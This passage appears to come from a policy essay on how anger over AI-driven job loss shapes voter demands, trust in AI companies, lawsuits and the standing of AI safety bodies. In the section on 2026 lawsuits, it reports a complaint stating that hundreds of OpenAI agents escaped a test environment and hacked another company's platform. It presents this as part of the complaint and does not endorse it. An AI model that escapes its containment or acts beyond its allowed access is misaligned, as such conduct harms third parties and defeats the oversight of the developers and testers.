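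The tariffs reduced imports and raised sales in protected industries, but at least half of the increase in sales came from higher prices. Firms also increased their spending on machinery considerably more than their payrolls. This is some evidence for Chugunova and colleagues' earlier warning that trade barriers might lead firms to automate more.

Autor and colleagues estimate that the import tariffs still added 0.81 points to Trump's share of the two-party vote in the average zone in 2020 and 2024, compared with 2016. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 0.1 to 1.5 points. Retaliation and farm aid made little difference. If the estimate is right, without the trade war Trump would have lost Michigan and Wisconsin in 2024 and won Pennsylvania by only about 4,000 votes, but he would still have become president.

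Voters may have known that the tariffs weren't helping them. People in protected zones were no more likely than others to report that their household income had improved. In a national poll in August 2019, 80% of Republican voters supported the tariffs, although 60% agreed that American consumers were paying for them. Autor and colleagues suggest that voters rewarded Trump for confronting China, not for any local benefit.

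The test for misperception is narrow, though. The income question covered only the past year, and a machinist whose pay has not risen may still believe that a tariff saved her job or expect the plant to start hiring next year.

The evidence that people with an old grievance against China reacted more strongly to the same tariff is also weaker than it looks. Trump's estimated gain was 1.07 points in zones that the China shock had hit harder and 0.46 points elsewhere. But the harder-hit zones also received about 2.3 times as much protection, because they made more of the goods that the tariffs covered, so the gain relative to the protection was about the same in both groups.

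Chinese imports really had destroyed many factory jobs, so these voters were largely right about the cause, and the tariffs are an example of a failed remedy rather than misplaced blame. But if a remedy can win votes without helping anyone when the blame is largely right, it could presumably do the same when the blame is wrong. A politician who benefits whether or not a measure works has little reason to find out if it did.

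This result may not hold for AI, because the tariffs targeted a foreign rival and voters might not reward a fight with American companies in the same way. The estimates also leave out nationwide effects, such as anger over higher prices.

### What people want when AI threatens their work

In *What If You See It?* (2025), Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig showed workers a video of a large language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos raised support for an automation tax and for AI regulation but not for traditional redistribution.

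The policies people support seem to depend on what worries them about technology. Bicchi, Kuo and Gallego's *Unpacking Technological Risks* uses survey data from Spain to distinguish the fear of losing a job to technology from "technostress", the strain of coping with new tools at work, and from a general unease about technology in the workplace. People who feared losing their jobs were modestly more likely to support some kinds of redistribution. Technostress and general unease were associated with support for protectionist policies, a category in which Gallego et al. include slowing technological change.

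Some of the demand for restricting AI may come from people who don't expect it to replace them. A nurse whose hospital changes its software every year might want limits on AI at work but have no use for a larger unemployment benefit. A government that assumed she was afraid for her job would misread what she wanted.

The Spanish results and the video experiment don't fully agree. Watching a machine do your main task should make you fear for your job, and in Spain that fear was associated with support for redistribution. The videos may have also caused broader alarm about AI. The Spanish correlations may also reflect differences between the people who hold each kind of worry.

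Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, tested whether news about jobs leads people to favor regulation. Some participants learned how technology would affect routine work, others learned how it would affect white-collar work, and a comparison group read something unrelated. The researchers expected the news to raise support for regulation, especially among people whose type of work it described. The average response was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI.

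Most people know little about AI or industrial robots. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, only 24% knew that large language models work by prediction. About 12% came close when estimating the number of industrial robots per thousand workers in their country, and most guessed too high. If people learn more about AI by using it, news about job losses could affect their policy demands more than it has so far. But people who know a lot about technology may also have jobs that AI can do, so their knowledge may not explain how they react to such news.

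Using AI does not always make people feel threatened. In *Rage against the machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) gave working-age people in Britain first-hand experience of ChatGPT. The users did not come to see their own jobs as more at risk, and they became more positive about AI on several issues. The results may differ from those of the video experiment because people who use ChatGPT to draft a letter see it as a helpful tool, while people who watch it do the central part of their job see it as a competitor.

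In *Does AI change what people expect from government*, the University of St.Gallen, where Haslberger works, notes that the study also dates from mid-2023, when ChatGPT was new and few workplaces had fully adopted it. The university expects that workers may feel more at risk as companies use AI more widely. When Hartley and colleagues later surveyed American workers, those workers already considered the risk substantial.

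Support for restrictions may also fall when opponents emphasize their costs. Gallego and Kuo, in *Preferences over AI Regulation*, surveyed people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and August 2024. They tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it and alternatives to government action. In most policy areas, the argument about costs reduced support for regulation the most. A poll that asks only whether people want stricter rules probably overstates how many would still want them after an industry campaign.

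None of this shows that people who fear for their jobs want AI safety law. Someone who tells a pollster she favors "AI regulation" could be thinking of layoffs, privacy, fake videos or a system that helps terrorists. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) sets out the choices policymakers face, such as whether to put innovation or safety first and whether to rely on public oversight or on companies regulating themselves. A paralegal's fear of losing her job might make her suspicious of self-regulation, but it would not help a legislator decide which dangers to test for.

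### Votes against data centers

Voters have had more chances to support limits on data centers than any other restriction. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, by CNBC's count. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

The news site Capital B reported that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, so these results don't necessarily show opposition to AI over the jobs it threatens. A resident who votes against a data center because it might raise her electricity bill isn't misplacing blame for job loss.

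Polling fits these local motives. In an October survey by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. About two-thirds opposed building new data centers in the United States, so some people who consider AI good for society must also oppose them. Even more people opposed data centers in their own communities. Fear for jobs can't easily explain that difference, because the software that replaces a local bookkeeper can run just as well in a data center 500 miles away as in one down the road.

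Some opponents may still be worried about work, but the published totals don't separate their motives. So the totals are weak evidence of anger over jobs, but they don't rule it out.

A local ban on data centers does little for displaced workers. If a town refuses a data center, an insurance office there can still buy AI that runs on servers in another state. The town also gives up any construction work the project would have brought.

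Limits on data centers might help AI safety if enough places adopted them. AI companies would have less computing power and might develop new systems more slowly, which could give researchers and regulators more time. But a zoning rule applies equally to a data center that trains a dangerous system and one that stores photographs, and it does not require companies to test their systems. Companies may also build elsewhere, possibly in countries with weaker oversight.

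### Other remedies for lost jobs

An automation tax targets job losses more directly. It places responsibility on whoever pays it, either the employer that replaces its staff or the company that sells the technology. But it is hard to decide what counts as automation. The same AI subscription might help a law firm take on more clients and allow an insurer to dismiss its claims staff. A tax on the subscription would apply to both, while a tax on replacing workers would require the government to prove why each job disappeared.

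The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, proposes taxing the hiring and training of workers more like investment in equipment or software. An American employer that pays a clerk $50,000 now also owes $3,825 in federal payroll tax on those wages, but it owes no such tax on $50,000 of software. Closing that gap would not require anyone to decide who was to blame for a layoff, but it would save few jobs where the software costs a tenth as much as the clerk.

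Another idea is for the government to own part of the industry. Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* reports that Trump was considering receiving shares from leading AI companies. Income from the shares could fund help for displaced workers, but the newsletter notes that some people worry about the incentives this would create. If a government owned a tenth of an AI company, it would reduce the value of its own shares by delaying a risky product. A policy that voters supported out of anger at AI companies could make the government more reluctant to regulate them.

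Layoff reporting, which Senators Hawley and Warner have proposed, could help correct mistakes about who or what was responsible for job losses, though it would not by itself help anyone who has lost a job. Companies now choose how to describe their job cuts, and a legal duty to answer the same questions in the same form would make their statements easier to compare and check. The questions would need to cover more than layoffs, because most of the harm that researchers have linked to AI so far consists of junior jobs that firms never advertised. If the law only required companies to say whether AI had caused a layoff, they might just give the explanations that suit them.

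Retraining is popular, perhaps because supporting it doesn't require blaming anyone. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) asked roughly 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States to consider a firm introducing new technology, then asked which government responses they favored. Retraining came first, ahead of options including social spending, a basic income, job guarantees and a tax on automation.

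In a survey of 24 countries, people who feared losing their jobs to technology tended to prefer better unemployment benefits or a tax on robots and technology companies to spending on education and retraining. People with degrees and high incomes were more likely to favor investment in skills. So some of the support for retraining may come from people who don't expect to need it. Retraining also helps only if there are other jobs to train for, which is hard to promise a graduate who has just spent four years preparing for a job that AI can now do.

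Misplaced blame is most likely to lead to limits on trade and immigration, because these remedies target foreigners. In Magistro and colleagues' experiment, restricting trade and restricting skilled immigration were the least popular responses, but participants had just read that technology was the cause. In an experiment in Spain, people were more likely to want the government to intervene when a firm was replacing its staff with foreign workers than when it was replacing them with robots. The cause did not affect how much redistribution they wanted. A politician who persuades voters that visa holders took jobs actually lost to AI could therefore increase demand for the wrong remedy.

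Limits on skilled visas might help an American programmer who competes with foreign programmers for a job, but they would not help her if software now does the work. They could also give her employer another reason to buy the software, and they might keep out foreign researchers who work on AI safety.

The table compares these remedies. Its last two columns are mostly inference, because few of the remedies have been in force long enough for anyone to study their effects on jobs lost to AI.

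| Measure | Whom it holds responsible | Effect on displaced workers | Effect on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center limits | AI companies and the owners of data centers | Almost none; employers can use AI from elsewhere | Might slow development if widespread; no testing |
| Automation tax | Employers that automate or companies that sell AI | Might save some jobs; could pay for benefits | Little, unless the revenue funds testing |
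| Public shares in AI companies | AI companies, as the main winners | Helps only if the government passes on the income | Could weaken oversight by giving the state a stake in growth |
| Layoff reporting | Employers, who must explain their decisions | No direct help; better evidence for later policy | Little |
| Retraining | Nobody | Helps if suitable jobs exist | None |
| Visa and trade limits | Foreign workers and governments | Little if AI does the work; tariffs did not bring back factory jobs | Little; visa limits could exclude safety researchers |

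No measure in the table requires a company to show that its AI system is safe. A legislature could pass all six and still have no rule on testing a model before release.

### Could anger over jobs help safety law?

People who care mainly about AI safety have reason to worry about this. Legislators have limited time and political capital, and a government that has banned data centers or taxed robots can tell voters that it has dealt with AI. The tariff study suggests that many voters may be satisfied even if nothing improves. Clumsy rules could also make later ones harder to pass. If a tax on AI raised insurance premiums and saved no jobs, opponents could point to the kind of costs that Gallego and Kuo found so effective in reducing support for regulation.

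Misplaced blame could hurt displaced workers. Suppose high interest rates cause most of a fall in hiring, but voters blame AI and their state restricts it. Hiring does not recover, and the unemployed would have been better off if the state had worked on improving their benefits instead. Even when AI is the cause, a local ban on data centers may replace help that would have reached the people who lost their jobs.

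The opposite argument is that anger over jobs could win safety laws the voter support they need. Few Americans name AI as their most important issue, and almost nobody has experienced the dangers that most concern safety researchers, such as a system that helps someone build a biological weapon. A threat to a person's own job is easier to imagine. Heinrich and Witko point out that workers have often called for regulation to protect themselves from threats in the labor market. A union that wants advance notice of layoffs could support a bill that also requires safety testing, and safety advocates could support the union's demand in return, even if neither group shares the other's fears.

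Such a bill might work even if some of its supporters wrongly blame AI for job losses. But those supporters will expect the law to protect jobs, and they may feel cheated if it contains only a testing rule.

The evidence for this second view is slightly more direct. Workers who watched AI do their core task became more supportive of AI regulation, whereas the case for crowding out depends largely on an analogy with tariffs. But none of these experiments made people choose between a safety rule and a measure to protect jobs, so they can't show which one a legislator would have to give up to keep the workers' support.

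An alliance of this kind could also be fragile. If AI destroyed fewer jobs than people feared, or if good benefits made the losses easier to bear, many of the workers would lose interest, even though an untested system would be just as dangerous. AI companies could also try to divide the two groups by offering to pay for retraining in return for lighter safety rules. That might be a good deal for a worker who joined only because of her job.

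## Does anger over jobs cost AI companies their legitimacy?

An AI company that offers to pay for retraining may want to protect its legitimacy as well as win lighter safety rules. Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that a company is entitled to do what it does, which is different from popularity. A student who uses ChatGPT every day might still think OpenAI has no right to build ever more powerful systems. People may also dislike a company, such as their bank, without ever questioning its right to exist. When a company does something people dislike, those who accept its right to operate will complain or take their business elsewhere, but those who don't will want a court or a legislature to stop it.

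Robot makers were too obscure to worry much about this, but the few American companies that lead in AI are famous, and their leaders have publicly predicted that the technology will put many people out of work.

### Forecasts from the people who build AI

In the best-known forecast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. American unemployment was then about 4%, so even the low end would mean roughly 10 million more people out of work. Adrian Wooldridge, a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, quotes two other chief executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI has speculated that some categories of job could be "totally, totally gone", and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir has predicted "deep societal upheavals".

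Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He suggested that such warnings supported the idea that only Anthropic should build the technology, which Anthropic denied ever claiming. Both men had commercial interests. Nvidia sells more chips if people welcome AI, and predicting that software will replace junior office workers gives employers a reason to buy it.

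The public was already pessimistic about jobs, so executives did not create the fear of job losses, though they may have reinforced it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, but 75% already expected this in 2023. Experts are less pessimistic than the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 39% of experts expected fewer jobs over 20 years, compared with 64% of Americans.

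The forecasts probably matter more for blame. A company whose chief executive predicted mass job losses can't later say that nobody foresaw them. Wooldridge argues that technology leaders have become targets partly because they warn of dire consequences "and go ahead anyway". This is plausible but remains a columnist's judgment. An experiment could test it by attributing the same forecast to an AI executive for some readers and an economist for others, then asking both groups whether AI companies should be allowed to continue.

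Keeping quiet would also be risky. If executives expected mass layoffs and didn't say so, people who lost their jobs would have a better reason to resent them.

### Developers and the employers who buy from them

Suppose an insurer replaces 200 claims clerks with software built on an OpenAI model. OpenAI made the replacement possible, but the insurer chose to dismiss the clerks rather than reassign them, and it decided how much notice to give them.

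When an insurer replaces its clerks with a system bought from OpenAI, both companies can argue that competition might have eliminated the jobs anyway. If OpenAI had refused to sell, the insurer could have bought a similar system from Google, so OpenAI's decision may have made little difference. If the insurer had kept its clerks, a cheaper rival might have taken its customers, and the clerks might still have lost their jobs. These excuses are weaker for the industry as a whole, because the leading developers together made the layoffs possible, even if none of them was indispensable.

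It is fair to blame an employer that had a realistic alternative to cutting jobs, or that cites AI to excuse cuts it made for other reasons. It is fair to blame a developer that markets its product as a substitute for staff, or that exaggerates what the product can do and leads employers to dismiss people the product can't replace. Blaming a developer is also fair, as a moral judgment, if it lobbies against help for those who lose their jobs.

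### What Gallup asked about trust

The most striking trust figures come from a 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University in Massachusetts. These are the changes from 2025:

| View | All adults, 2025 | All adults, 2026 | Aged 18–29, 2025 | Aged 18–29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% | 27% | 30% | 20% |
| AI does more harm than good | 31% | 39% | 36% | 47% |
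| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years | 73% | 79% | 62% | 75% |

The share of young adults with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Republicans remained the most trusting political group, but their trust also fell the most, from 41% to 35%.

The question in Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) was "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" The answers measure trust in companies that use AI more than trust in those that develop it, though people often read such figures as a verdict on AI companies. A respondent might have been thinking of OpenAI, but also of a supermarket that sets prices with an algorithm or an employer whose software rejected her job application.

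It also doesn't measure legitimacy directly. Many people don't trust casinos to behave responsibly but accept their right to operate. Measuring legitimacy would require asking whether AI companies should be allowed to build more powerful systems, and who should decide.

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) comes closer because its survey covered AI companies as a named group. It reports net trust, the percentage who trust an institution to use AI responsibly minus the percentage who don't. For example, an institution that 35% trust and 49% don't scores −14, which is the score AI companies received. Almost all the other institutions also had negative scores, including large technology companies (−18), news organizations (−22) and the federal government (−28).

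### Is the distrust about jobs?

Comparing age groups suggests that fear for jobs is not the main cause of distrust in businesses. People under 30 trusted businesses the least, yet Gallup found that they were less likely than people aged 45 to 59 to expect AI to reduce jobs (75% versus 84%).

The two attitudes haven't moved together over time, either. More Americans expected job losses in 2026 than in 2023, but trust in businesses' use of AI was also somewhat higher.

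Defenders of the jobs explanation can reply that people's forecasts of national job losses are a poor measure of fear for their own jobs. A 58-year-old accountant may expect AI to eliminate many jobs but still expect to keep hers until she retires, while a 22-year-old has a whole career at stake. Young people's trust also fell in the same year their expectations about jobs worsened. Marco Marabelli, a professor at Bentley University, thinks young people fear companies will use AI instead of hiring them, but he also mentions their concern about the electricity and water data centers use.

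In other surveys, many complaints about AI have little to do with work. Brookings' *Policy, not PR, will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* cites a Pew survey from September 2025 in which 61% of adults under 30 said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and 58% said it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Both figures were about 20 points higher than among people 65 and older. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good rose over a year from 54% to 64% for education and from 44% to 55% for their own daily lives.

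Trust in AI companies seems to depend partly on income, though perhaps not because poorer people's jobs are more exposed to AI. In the Morning Consult data, AI companies had a net trust score of +11 among people earning more than $100,000 and −22 among those earning less than $50,000. AI overlaps most with well-paid office work, so if distrust came mainly from exposure, high earners would probably be the less trusting group. They may expect to gain from AI, or may have enough savings to cope with losing a job. Resentment of business in general could also explain some of the distrust. Eight in ten Americans in the Bentley survey thought businesses had raised prices more than necessary to increase their profits, and someone who believes that has little reason to trust the same businesses with AI.

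Fear for jobs is probably one cause of distrust, especially among the young, but these polls don't show that it is the main one. To settle this, pollsters would have to ask people who distrust AI developers for their main reason, with jobs, privacy, safety, wealth and political power among the choices.

### The attacks of April 2026

Two violent attacks in one week made the hostility harder to ignore. Early on April 6, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis city councilman Ron Gibson while he and his eight-year-old son slept. Neither was hurt. Associated Press' *Indianapolis councilman says someone fired shots at his home* (2026) reported that the attacker left a note that read "No Data Centers". Four days later, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco.

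Gibson had just supported rezoning land in his district for a data center. The Washington Times (2026) reported that police called the shooting "isolated" and "targeted" and had made no arrests by the next day. A week later, police had still not given details of a suspect or a motive, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The note shows what the attacker opposed but not why. A researcher quoted by the Associated Press said that data centers attract extremists with anti-technology, anti-government and environmental views. Gibson had argued that the project would create about 300 jobs over three years.

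Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas with attempted murder over the attack on Altman's home, and he pleaded not guilty. According to authorities cited in Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he had written about AI's supposed danger to humanity and had traveled to San Francisco to kill Altman. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he had lost a job or was angry about others losing theirs.

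Wooldridge compares the two attacks to those of the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed more than a thousand machines between 1811 and 1817. The comparison is misleading in one important way, because the Luddites attacked machines that threatened their livelihoods, whereas there is no evidence that either attack in 2026 was about work. Two crimes are also very weak evidence of what the public thinks, since a person can want AI companies closed down and still be horrified by an attack on someone's home.

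### Lawsuits that ask courts to stop development

Lawsuits filed in 2026 challenge the companies' legitimacy more directly. On November 12, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs deny that the companies are entitled to continue this work at all, whereas someone who sues over a faulty car usually wants money or a repair.

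The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is about safety. It begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and hacked another company's platform. It then covers the risk of biological weapons and of humans losing control of AI. The plaintiffs also use the companies' own warnings against them, quoting Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world".

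State governments have sued too. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. In September, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Three days after the nonprofits filed their suit, California accused OpenAI of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

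These cases don't mean that nobody is angry about jobs, because lawyers choose complaints that a court can act on. Hacking someone's computers is illegal, but selling software that does a clerk's work generally isn't, so a displaced clerk would have a hard time suing OpenAI however much she blamed it. The cases do show that opponents can challenge the companies' right to operate without mentioning employment.

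### How the companies respond

Some of the companies' responses address jobs directly. Anthropic publishes data on the tasks people use Claude for, which Muro and colleagues used to map exposed counties. Such data helps outsiders see where AI is spreading, but the company decides what to release, and records of chatbot use can't show whether anyone lost a job as a result.

Executives have also proposed ways to share the gains. In a 2021 essay, Altman suggested that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund for all American adults. A company worth $1 trillion would contribute $25 billion in shares in the first year. In the interview in which he predicted mass job losses, Amodei suggested that perhaps 3% of the revenue from AI use could go to the government to redistribute. Neither idea costs a company anything unless legislators adopt it. Skeptics can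 also point out that OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC that campaigns for light regulation, although Anthropic backs a rival super PAC.

On safety, Swenson reports that some chief executives have said they support slowing development. After Florida asked for outside oversight, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal. OpenAI also said rules should cover the whole industry, not just one company.

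Critics tend to treat such statements as too late or insincere. Dozens of technology companies signed an open letter warning of AI's dangers. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen replied that they had fought "tooth and nail against meaningful regulation" and now wanted help with dangers they had helped create, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. Branch's criticism concerned safety, but critics could easily say the same of an executive who predicts mass unemployment while selling the software that would cause it.

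In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), the law professor Nathaniel Persily says that many Americans, judging by their experience with the past 20 years of technology, aren't convinced they will be among the winners from AI. Better publicity is unlikely to change their minds, but a company could give people a different experience this time, for instance by paying into a fund before a law requires it to.

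## Could the anger turn on the bodies that oversee AI safety?

Someone who thinks AI companies have no right to build more powerful systems might welcome the people who test those systems, or might see them as part of the same establishment.

The British government set up its AI Security Institute, first called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 to test advanced models for dangers such as helping people make biological weapons. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tested models under voluntary agreements with the companies. The EU AI Office has more power because it enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test models, often with access that the companies grant. None of these bodies was set up to protect jobs. The AI Act does regulate software that employers use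 to hire or dismiss people, but it doesn't stop employers from replacing workers with software.

There is no direct evidence that anger over jobs has harmed any of these bodies. The main polls on AI and work cover companies, parties and the government in general, not testing institutes. Anger over jobs did not cause the biggest change to one of these bodies. In 2025, the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name, and presented this as a way to help American innovation.

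Any account of a future backlash against AI safety bodies is inference. Voters might come to see these bodies as allies of the AI companies, feel that the bodies let them down over jobs, or lose faith in public institutions altogether.

### Guilt by association

Safety testers have to work closely with AI companies because they need access to unreleased models, and they recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the companies do. Someone who blames the companies for a lost job could see this as collusion.

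Critics already make a similar charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes for its own benefit the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was chiefly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting startups.

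Safety rules can protect large companies from competition. If a law required $5 million of testing for each new model, testing one model would take 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 25% for a startup that earns $20 million. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by exempting small firms. California's safety law, for example, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

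Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the accusation "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) called the idea that safety talk is just a commercial tactic "a convenient line" for people who want faster AI development.

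Sacks was defending startups, not displaced workers, and he was criticizing a company and the state laws it supported. But a politician seeking workers' votes could reuse his argument. A clerk who hears that AI companies wrote the safety rules has a reason to distrust whoever enforces them. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* argues that the industry's concentrated capital and heavy investment have increased its interest in regulatory capture, so this distrust may persist.

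A year later, Anthropic faced nearly the opposite complaint. Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so the government could not block a model solely because it put people out of work.

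The draft would let independent evaluators take payment from the company whose model they were checking, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) objected that evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The rule on payment would not prevent this, because a company unhappy with a strict evaluator could hire a more lenient one next time. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because banks paid them to rate mortgage securities, and the agencies got much of the blame afterward.

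Hashim concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety, though he praised the draft bill's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the wording that would override state laws. He also said the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside the company to Amodei's renewed call for regulation.

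Sacks and the safety advocates both suspected Anthropic of writing rules to suit itself, though he thought it wanted too much regulation and they thought it wanted too little. Their remedies were very different. The safety advocates saw distrust of an AI company as a reason to strengthen the bodies that oversee it, so they wanted stricter standards for evaluators and a government with more power to stop a dangerous model. But they are specialists, and a displaced worker may not distinguish a company from its testers.

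Polling suggests that the public distinguishes to some extent between technology companies and the bodies that oversee them. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, Americans most often wanted international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations to decide how advanced AI develops. Technology companies came fourth.

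But people who want regulators to decide may not trust the ones that exist. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, while 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. The public may therefore distrust a body such as CAISI more for being part of the government than for working with AI companies. More Democrats than Republicans doubted the government, perhaps because a Republican was president, so these doubts could shift after an election.

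### Disappointment over jobs

A paralegal who has lost her job to software may wonder what her government's AI safety institute was for. The staff there consider a model safe if it won't help a terrorist or escape human control, but she might reasonably have thought that safety included her livelihood.

Many people seem to expect AI regulation to help with jobs. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller results from the survey of 6,000 Americans and Canadians described earlier. Participants watched a video showing how an employee might use ChatGPT and answered questions about its effects on wages, hiring and prices. They then chose up to three of ten policies for managing the downsides of new technology. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular choices overall.

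The largest group, at 37.5%, felt threatened by AI and was keener to regulate it than the optimists, who made up 33.5%. The survey dates from November 2023, and some participants may have been thinking of dangers other than job loss. But the question about regulation followed a series of questions about work, so many of those who chose regulation probably hoped it would save jobs.

Safety testing won't protect workers from being replaced by AI. It could even speed up their replacement, since an insurer is more likely to let a model process claims if the model reliably follows instructions. A safety institute could do its work perfectly and still disappoint most of the people who wanted AI regulated.

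For now, obscurity probably protects the safety bodies from blame, as it protected the makers of industrial robots. A law requiring a public body to approve each model before release would make that body more effective but also easier to blame, because its approval would be one of the steps that led to a layoff. An employer could truthfully say that the government had cleared the software. In the GM experiment, people blamed the government more when the explanation for the plant closures involved a policy.

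### Loss of faith in institutions

Fear for jobs might also weaken people's trust in democratic institutions in general, and so turn them away from the safety bodies even if they have no opinion of those bodies. The best evidence for this is Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*.

Granulo and colleagues began with a 2021 survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. On a five-point scale, where 3 is neutral and higher numbers indicate a stronger belief that AI destroys more jobs than it creates, the average answer was 3.16, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*. That is only a slight lean toward pessimism, though ScienceBlog calls it "well above" the midpoint. People who thought AI replaced workers were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with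 technology, even after the researchers controlled for political views, attitudes toward technology and personal characteristics.

That correlation could arise because people who distrust the political system also expect the worst from AI. Granulo and colleagues therefore ran experiments with nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Each participant read about a future in which AI either eliminates more jobs than it creates or creates more than it eliminates. Those who read about job losses reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments.

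ScienceBlog describes the effect in the British experiment as "very large". By one common convention, that means a gap of at least 1.2 standard deviations between the groups, which would be far bigger than the effects in the layoff experiments. An effect that large from a short text calls for some caution. Participants were imagining a future, and someone can believe that mass unemployment would damage democracy without trusting parliament any less today.

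The comparison is also between a pessimistic story and an optimistic one. If the optimistic story raised trust, the pessimistic one may have lowered it by much less than the full gap. According to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, the researchers did not study the psychological mechanism. The published results also do not show how long the effect lasts. The political statements that Battiston and colleagues tested no longer affected policy views after two months.

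Even if fear for jobs does reduce trust, much more would have to happen before voters attacked a safety institute. People in these experiments became less willing to take part in politics, and people who withdraw from politics don't usually campaign to abolish an agency. The risk is that few voters would object if a government wanted to cut an institute's budget or an AI company lobbied for weaker testing.

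Battiston and colleagues' results differ somewhat, since their pessimistic statement about jobs increased demand for government action. The two studies asked about different things, so both could be right. Someone can want the government to act on AI, doubt that it will, and see little point in getting involved.

### What happened to the trade institutions

Borwein and colleagues see "striking parallels" between the disruption AI may cause and the earlier shock from trade, which led to a backlash against globalization. The targets of that backlash included the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the European Union, which are the closest precedents for the AI safety bodies.

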